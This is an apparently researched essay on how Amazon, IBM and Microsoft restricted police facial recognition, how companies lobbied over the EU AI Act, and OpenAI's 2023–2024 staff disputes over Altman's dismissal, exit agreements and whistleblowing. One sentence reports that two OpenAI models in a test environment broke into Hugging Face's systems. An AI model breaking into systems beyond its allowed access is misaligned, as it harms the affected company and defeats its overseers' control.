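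Amazon was right that the audit did not measure false matches in police searches. But its assurance that police searches were safe depended on a setting that at least one police customer ignored. In December 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, published better evidence on matching from tests of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition, which it said could not be downloaded for testing outside its cloud.

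### Staff letters and shareholder votes

In June 2018, a month after the ACLU revealed the police sales, Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive. They asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop providing cloud services to Palantir, which supplied the immigration authorities, but Amazon kept selling facial recognition to police. In October an anonymous employee wrote that 450 colleagues had signed the letter. That was fewer than one in a thousand of Amazon's more than 600,000 employees, most of whom worked in warehouses.

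Microsoft employees wrote to their chief executive, Satya Nadella, the same month, asking the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). More than 100 initially signed the letter. Microsoft had advertised that its cloud could help the agency use facial recognition. Nadella answered that the work consisted of things like email and document management, and Microsoft kept the contract.

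Less than a month later, however, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called on Congress to regulate facial recognition, citing the ICE dispute. In December 2018 he warned of biased decisions, lost privacy and government mass surveillance, in a passage that Buolamwini quoted to a House committee (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). Smith also feared a commercial race to the bottom, in which a company that turned down harmful sales would lose them to a competitor. A firm that tests alone while its rival skips the test faces the same problem, and Smith proposed the same solution, a law binding every vendor. He did not want to ban all government use, which he said "risks being cruel in its humanitarian effect", since the technology could help find missing children.

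The staff letter may well have hastened Microsoft's call for regulation, which came soon after, but the employees did not get what they asked for.

In April 2019, 26 AI researchers outside Amazon publicly asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to police. Metz and Singer report in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology* that the signers included experts at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, also signed. Having left the company, she could object publicly with less risk than when she worked there.

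Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition on 22 May 2019, the day that Buolamwini asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Amazon had tried to keep the proposals off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission did not allow it. A proposal to stop sales to governments until the board was satisfied about civil rights won 2.4% of the vote. The other, which asked for an independent study, won 27.5%, a considerable minority given that Bezos alone controlled about 16% of the votes. Shareholders rejected further proposals on the subject on 27 May 2020, two weeks before Amazon limited sales to police.

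### Washington State's law

Microsoft wanted a law on facial recognition, and its home state of Washington passed one before Congress did. The governor signed it on 31 March 2020, and it took effect in July 2021. Before using facial recognition, a state or local agency must publish a report on how it will use the technology, invite comments and hold public meetings. A trained person must review decisions with legal consequences, such as a refusal of housing or a loan. Police generally need a warrant to track someone or identify people in real time, except in emergencies, and may not use a match as the only evidence for an arrest or search. Vendors must let outsiders test their products for accuracy and for differences between groups.

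Smith praised the law as a breakthrough and a model for other states. The ACLU of Washington had wanted a moratorium and thought the law would legitimise police use instead of preventing it. The law's exceptions left room for police discretion, and the agency that wanted the technology would write its own report. The governor vetoed a section creating a task force to study facial recognition because the legislature had not funded it. The bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft, which made critics suspicious.

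The law contains real safeguards, particularly the warrant requirement and the independent tests, but it probably placed little burden on Microsoft. The company already sold face recognition through an online service that outsiders could test, as Buolamwini and Gebru had done, and the law still allowed its sale. The law did not override stricter local rules, and in 2021 King County, where Microsoft has its headquarters, banned its own agencies from using the technology.

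### What each company gave up in June 2020

IBM acted first, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software to anyone. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reported that the letter opposed the use of any vendor's technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights and freedoms". The decision had no end date, but it covered only "general purpose" software and did not rule out systems built for a particular client. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would also continue to support existing customers.

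Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for one year. In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, the company said it hoped the year would give Congress time to write suitable rules. Organisations that help trafficking victims and missing children could keep using Rekognition. Amazon did not define "police" in the statement or say whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as ICE, to which it had pitched the product in 2018.

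Microsoft followed on 11 June. Smith said it would not sell the technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). The pledge did not cover foreign police or, as worded, federal agencies. Smith also acknowledged that Microsoft had no American police departments as customers for the product (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new*). A week later the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

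The effect of a moratorium that waits for legislation depends on the law that ends it. If Congress had done nothing, Amazon's would have expired after a year and Microsoft's would have continued. Either company could lobby for a permissive law and then resume sales with Congress's approval. This is one reason civil rights groups disagreed about how much to celebrate. The ACLU welcomed Amazon's pause but still asked for a complete ban on police use, and other advocates called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

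### Why the companies moved

The protests over George Floyd's murder explain the timing. A Minneapolis police officer killed Floyd on 25 May, and all three companies acted between 14 and 17 days later. Krishna named Floyd in his letter. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, reports that Amazon gave no reason for the timing. But the company had resisted pressure from staff, critics and some shareholders for two years, and nothing else had changed so abruptly.

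Audits and campaigns help explain why the companies responded to the protests by limiting facial recognition, which had nothing to do with the killing. They had already given the public a specific complaint about racial bias in a product the companies could withdraw. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits Buolamwini and Raji's research and years of pressure from civil society groups and investors. The ACLU had led a coalition against the sales since 2018, and San Francisco had banned use by city agencies, including the police, in May 2019.

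Employees probably had less influence on these decisions than on Project Maven. Amazon did almost exactly what its staff had asked for, but only two years later, in 2020. The letter from Microsoft employees concerned a different contract, which the company kept. IBM gave up the most, although it had faced no comparable public campaign by its staff over the technology. Dissent may still have contributed indirectly by keeping the subject in the news and making inaction more embarrassing in front of recruits.

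IBM's withdrawal also put competitive pressure on the other companies, because reporters then asked what they would do. The limits cost the companies little current income. They mainly gave up possible future sales, and they also removed a source of bad publicity. IBM's face recognition business reportedly brought in little revenue, and according to press reports, the Washington County sheriff paid about $7 a month for Rekognition after an initial $700 to load its jail photographs.

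The body-camera maker Axon is a useful comparison because police are its main customers. It came out against facial recognition in 2019, before the protests, following the advice of an outside ethics board, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition*. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that could check faces against a watch list.

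### The limits after 2020

Amazon made its moratorium indefinite on 18 May 2021, shortly before it would have expired (ACLU of Washington, 2021). The moratorium was still in Amazon's service terms in 2025. It covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons, so police may still use Rekognition's other functions. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to find items such as weapons in images. Amazon denied that this violated the moratorium and pointed out that Rekognition does much besides comparing faces.

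Microsoft wrote its restriction into the terms of use for its face service, and in 2024 it also barred American police from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud. IBM's limit was narrower than its 2020 announcement suggested. In 2023 journalists revealed that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to develop a British government platform that police and immigration officials would use to match fingerprints and faces. IBM said this was consistent with its commitment because the system was not a general-purpose product and could not scan crowds in video. All three companies write and interpret their own restrictions, and no outside body checks that they follow them.

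Police could also buy from other companies. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet, continued to supply them. In January 2020 Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, after a search that used other suppliers' software. Smith said the three companies' restrictions would achieve less if their competitors did not join them, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*.

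Congress never passed the law. The police reform bill that Democrats proposed in June 2020 would have restricted federal officers' use of facial recognition, including with body cameras, but it died in the Senate. A stricter bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, dates from the same month. Its sponsors introduced it yet again in September 2026, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). It would forbid federal agencies to identify people by their faces, voices or gait until Congress passed another act permitting it, so the ban, unlike Amazon's original pause, would continue if Congress did nothing. The bill would also tie some federal grants to similar local moratoriums, keep unlawfully gathered data out of court and allow victims to sue.

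The European Union has restricted police use of live face recognition by law, but American rules still depend on where a person lives. Milwaukee's police no longer use the technology, but *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* (Blake, 2026) found that cases involving its past use were still in the courts. In New Jersey, sponsors of a bill on police use said in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) that they wanted to understand how officers use the technology before deciding on restrictions.

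## The EU AI Act: companies bargain over a law written to protect rights

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The Act binds any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Companies lobbied over the early drafts, the final negotiations and the amendments of July 2026. The law now matches several of their requests, including a long delay for its strictest category, but it also includes binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, which many companies had opposed. Employees took little visible part on either side.

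### What the Act requires

The Act regulates AI mostly by use. It bans a few uses, including untargeted scraping of photographs from the internet to build face recognition databases, which is how Clearview AI built its own. The first bans took effect in February 2025.

The next category is "high-risk" AI. Euronews (2025) gives as examples software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The category also includes AI that performs a safety function in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. A company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee it.

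General-purpose models do not fit easily into this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore gives their developers separate duties. Developers must document each model, give information about it to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them for "systemic" risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

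Article 27, which deals with rights most directly, requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. A bank that wants to score loan applicants with AI must describe how it will use the system and how often, which people the system could affect, how it might harm them, who will supervise it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank must then send the results to a national authority.

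This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about customers. A private employer that screens CVs generally does not need an assessment, although its software is high-risk. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so OpenAI does not have to assess how a bank's use of its model will affect the bank's customers.

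### OpenAI's requests in private and in public

The Commission proposes EU laws, then the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, negotiate the text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. By 2022, some drafts suggested treating general-purpose AI as high-risk regardless of its use.

OpenAI lobbied to limit what the Act would treat as high-risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents obtained under freedom of information rules. They show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and that the company sent a seven-page White Paper three months later. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company described its own safety measures and asked legislators to drop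 an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also asked them to exempt minor uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting a job description, and to let developers make urgent safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. The position did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it omitted the amendment that OpenAI disliked. It created a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties, which OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of rights groups. Daniel Leufer of the rights group Access Now read the White Paper as a request to trust OpenAI to regulate itself. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported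 the EU's goal of safe AI.

The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but they do not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google were also arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose. This argument has some merit, since a developer cannot foresee every use of a model. However, a bank cannot easily correct a bias in a model it did not train and may not be able to inspect, which is a reason to give both the developer and the bank some duties. The request about safety updates would have served both the public and OpenAI, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw should be able to fix it the same day.

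OpenAI was publicly asking for regulation. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. On 24 May he said in London that the EU's draft would amount to "overregulating" and that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). He said the company would try to comply, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible" (ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*). Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, answered that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

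Supporting licences for the most powerful future systems is consistent with opposing heavy duties on everything a company already sells. But OpenAI does not seem to have offered Brussels a strict alternative. A Commission source told Perrigo that, at the 2022 meeting, the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". The OpenAI White Paper that followed mostly proposed ways to narrow the draft law.

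### The European campaign against duties for models

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives criticized Parliament's draft in an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* and the other EU institutions. Fortune (2023) reported that they included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens, and The Next Web (2023) also listed Mistral AI, a new French developer of general-purpose models. The signers objected that the draft would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They expected disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and warned that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their money (heise online's *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*).

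The cost argument is stronger for Mistral than for Google, because fixed costs such as documentation and safety tests weigh more heavily on a start-up. The final Act partly addresses this concern by presuming systemic risk only for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a level very few models had reached in 2023.

Cédric O, a former French digital minister, helped initiate the letter and handled Mistral's relations with the EU. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), O played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose regulation of foundation models. The German start-up Aleph Alpha put similar pressure on Berlin. Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy jointly supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes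 of conduct" in November 2023. Under such a system, developers would have to adopt rules, but the industry would have a large say in their content.

The negotiators did not accept that proposal. Their December 2023 deal included binding duties for all general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones, and further duties for the most advanced. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and two allied groups still complained that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted" (Corporate Europe Observatory (2024)). This overstates what the companies won, although the duties for general-purpose models were lighter than those for high-risk systems.

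The same groups counted the meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023 and found that 78% were with corporate interests. They concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales" (Corporate Europe Observatory (2024)). The count shows who had access but not how that access affected officials' decisions. The link between Mistral and the French position is more persuasive evidence of influence, though the French government had its own reason to side with the company because it wanted a national competitor to OpenAI.

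Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) argued that the lobbying sacrificed fundamental rights to corporate profits. However, the final law kept Article 27, which requires banks and public bodies to assess effects on rights. Model developers had less reason to fight this duty because it fell on others. Most of the companies' published complaints concerned foundation models and the breadth of the high-risk category.

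### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not explain in detail how. Thirteen independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced ones.

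Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. A developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Those that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

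By the autumn of 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had fought the duties the Code explains. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk’s xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

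Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary AI Code, though the Act still applied to its models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025)). Officials could indeed extend the law without a vote if they treated a voluntary code as the real test of compliance. But Kaplan did not identify the measures he meant, and OpenAI, which had the same duties, considered the Code a workable way to meet them.

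The signatures are only modest evidence that companies accept limits on their conduct, because the signers already had to obey the underlying law and had helped to shape the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that nearly 400 organisations took part in the drafting, but that the experts also held separate workshops for model developers, about half of them American. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said that one could see this as a compromise, since the Act had not required the drafters to include civil society.

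### The appeals for delay and the Digital Omnibus

In July 2025, 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. Kaplan cited their letter when Meta refused the Code (TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won’t sign EU’s AI code, Kaplan says*). Several European companies, including Mistral, wanted a two-year delay, but the Commission declined (The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. But in November, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

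The companies had a good argument about legal uncertainty. The Act states many of its duties for high-risk systems in general terms and relies on technical standards to make them precise. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If a company follows an official standard, the authorities presume that it complies. Until there is a standard, the company has to guess what "appropriate" means for a CV scanner, and may have to redesign the product when the standard arrives.

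Both the standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their main point of contact, which was due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* and the amending law itself both attribute the delay to the missing standards and guidelines.

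Rights groups replied that people would go without protection in the meantime. More than 100 civil society organisations called the whole Omnibus package, which also proposed changes to privacy law, the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Campaigners also pointed to the industry's resources. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That sum covers far more than the AI Act, and the most prominent appeal for a delay came from European industrial companies.

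Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament (2026)). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and lending by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

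Some effects will outlast the delay. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market when they begin, unless its maker significantly changes the design. If a company first sells a CV scanner in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the duties. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their software, and many do so every year.

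The Omnibus weakened other duties too. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which will get its own AI safety rules, out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission had proposed that makers no longer have to register a system in a public database if they decide it is exempt from the high-risk category. Legislators kept this requirement but reduced the information makers must provide.

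It also bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans have been in force since 2 December 2026. They cover apps designed for the purpose, and general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office alongside the delays.

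### Requests and results

| Provision | What companies asked for | The law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | OpenAI: do not classify them as high-risk by default | They have separate, generally lighter duties |
| AI output that could pass for human work | OpenAI: rely on labelling instead of a high-risk classification | Providers must mark AI output; older systems had until 2 December 2026 |
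| Minor uses in hiring and education | OpenAI: exempt tasks such as drafting job descriptions | An exemption covers systems that do not materially influence decisions, but not those that profile people |
| Binding duties for model developers | Mistral and other European firms: avoid heavy regulation regardless of use | Duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
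| Timetable | European firms: delay the Act by two years | High-risk duties start 12 or 16 months late; the duties for models started on time |
| Assessment of effects on rights | No prominent separate request | The duty remains but starts in December 2027; users may reuse parts of a data protection assessment |

Companies did best where they could point to a practical defect in the law. Legislators could cite the missing standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties without having to trust the industry. Model developers had a weaker case for delay because the Code already described how they could comply.

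The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, and several civil society groups had urged EU leaders to pay for independent checks because the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

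### The missing employees

No publicly known staff protest over the Act matched the scale of the Project Maven letter. The employees who took part in the debate mostly supported their companies' positions. Three OpenAI employees presented the company's concerns to the Commission in 2022, and Meta's chief AI scientist signed the executives' letter in 2023.

OpenAI's staff affected the debate in November 2023 by threatening to resign en masse after the company's board dismissed Altman. They were not asking for a law, but Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the episode showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders".

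Employees may have stayed silent without agreeing with the lobbying. Many probably did not know about it, since OpenAI's White Paper stayed unpublished for nine months. A dispute over the definition of "high-risk" is also much harder for staff to organise around than a contract to analyse drone video, and those who knew the details may have agreed with their employer.

Companies changed their behaviour without visible pressure from staff. In 2023 Altman talked about leaving Europe, but two years later OpenAI signed the Code. By then the Act was law, and signing was the easier way to comply.

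The Act does give employees a new way to object. The AI Office runs a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report suspected violations, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people from retaliation if they report breaches of the Act. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, running in a test environment, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned about it from a corporate blog post.

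## OpenAI in 2024: departures, exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI has twice reversed a decision within a week under pressure from current or former employees. In November 2023 nearly all its staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Six months later, a few people who had left exposed contracts that stopped former staff from criticising the company. Their disclosures helped bring about new whistleblower rules, but most of these rules protect only some of the people who might want to speak out.

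### The staff ultimatum of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business. The directors had a duty to the organisation's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to its investors. Their power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, was the strongest check on him inside the company. They dismissed him on 17 November, saying only that he "was not consistently candid with the board", according to Vox.

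Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. That was more than nine in ten employees, compared with about one in twenty at Google who had signed the letter against Project Maven. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned after five days, and most of the board left.

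These employees would have risked little by leaving, because Microsoft was ready to hire them all together and nobody had to go first. Staying under the old board might have lost them money, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many staff also admired Altman, and the board had given them no detailed reason to think worse of him.

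The staff who opposed Altman's dismissal were not knowingly choosing profit over safety. A law firm hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety. But in May, Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whoever was right, every later board would know that dismissing a popular chief executive could drive away most of its staff. Employee dissent usually challenges management, but here employees whose own wealth depended on the company's commercial success protected management from the only people with authority to remove it.

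### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's supply grew fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4%.

People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that it never came close to receiving the 20% of computing power it had been promised.

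Sutskever and Leike left in the middle of that month. Sutskever did not criticise the company publicly. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work to other groups.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered in a statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces in full. They thanked Leike and cited the work done to release GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. They also said they would delay releasing a model that had not reached their "safety bar". They argued that experience with real systems was the best guide to making later ones safe. That position is respectable, and it might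 have been a good reason not to promise a fifth of the company's computers to research on systems that did not yet exist. But OpenAI had made the promise, and the statement did not mention computing power, the easiest of Leike's complaints to check.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those most worried about the company were among the first to go, as Hirschman would have predicted. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI created a board committee on safety and security at the end of May, but Altman sat on it until September.

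### How the exit agreements worked

Few of the people who left explained why. On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) revealed one likely reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed.

The company could get people to sign because most of their expected pay came as equity. Staff in Silicon Valley generally regard equity that has vested as theirs, like salary already in the bank. The documents that former employees leaked to Vox show how OpenAI made it conditional:

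1. Company documents said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days to keep their vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, so a new recruit had little reason to worry about it.
2. When the employee resigned, OpenAI sent the actual release, which contained the non-disparagement clause and a duty of secrecy.
3. In two cases, the papers expired after seven days. One person who asked for more time to consult a lawyer was told that not signing "could impact your equity".
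4. When another refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. He would keep his units, but he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into money.

The last threat could be almost as effective as confiscation, because equity is worth very little if its owner can never sell it. It also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity away. In return for their silence, departing employees received only what they had already earned. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

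The secrecy clause made the arrangement hard to expose because anyone who signed could not mention it. Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. He said publicly that he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he could confirm the terms to reporters, and hundreds of pages of documents followed. Someone with a large mortgage or a sick child could hardly have refused, which may be why the clause stayed secret for years.

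### What OpenAI changed

Altman apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Altman's signature on company documents from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to cancel equity or block its sale, and Kwon's signature on a letter stating the 60-day rule.

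Altman's signature does not settle what he knew, because executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had by then moved to Anthropic, accused him in a 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about what he knew, according to Fortune (2025). The declaration accompanied a brief that twelve former employees submitted in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

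By 23 May OpenAI had removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clauses were mutual, and began notifying them. It did not at first promise to let its critics take part in tender offers, but CNBC reported in June that it would treat current and former staff equally in those offers.

OpenAI's change to its exit agreements is better evidence than the Maven case that dissent can change a company. OpenAI acted within six days of the exposure, no competitor was making the same change, and no new law required it. If the company had indeed spotted the problem in April, it might have made some revision anyway, though its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring. OpenAI gave up no revenue, only a means of punishing critics that it said it had never used. It kept its ordinary confidentiality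 agreements, so former researchers could now criticize the company but still could not reveal most of the evidence.

Anthropic also gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements that July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Seven were former OpenAI employees, four were current OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

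The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns about risk with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
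4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle two weeks earlier. The fourth was the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the proper channels had failed and publish information that could not be made secret again. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that executives have reason to fear disclosures of trade secrets in the name of safety. The signers had partly anticipated this concern by agreeing that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential material unnecessarily. A company could therefore discourage leaks by building a channel its staff trusted. OpenAI replied that it already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

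The letter did not name a dangerous model or describe an incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* does, however, quote Kokotajlo telling The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first. Outsiders could not tell whether the signers knew of something specific and were honouring their confidentiality agreements, or were objecting to the company's general direction.

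Only four current employees signed this letter, while more than 700 had signed the November letter supporting Altman. Employees who signed in November were in the majority and were protecting the value of their shares. Others may have agreed with the June letter but not signed it because doing so risked their jobs.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investor-protection law. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, they referred to a formal complaint and asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. They objected that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get the company's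 permission before speaking to regulators and to give up their right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long championed whistleblowers, obtained the letter and wrote to OpenAI that its agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures".

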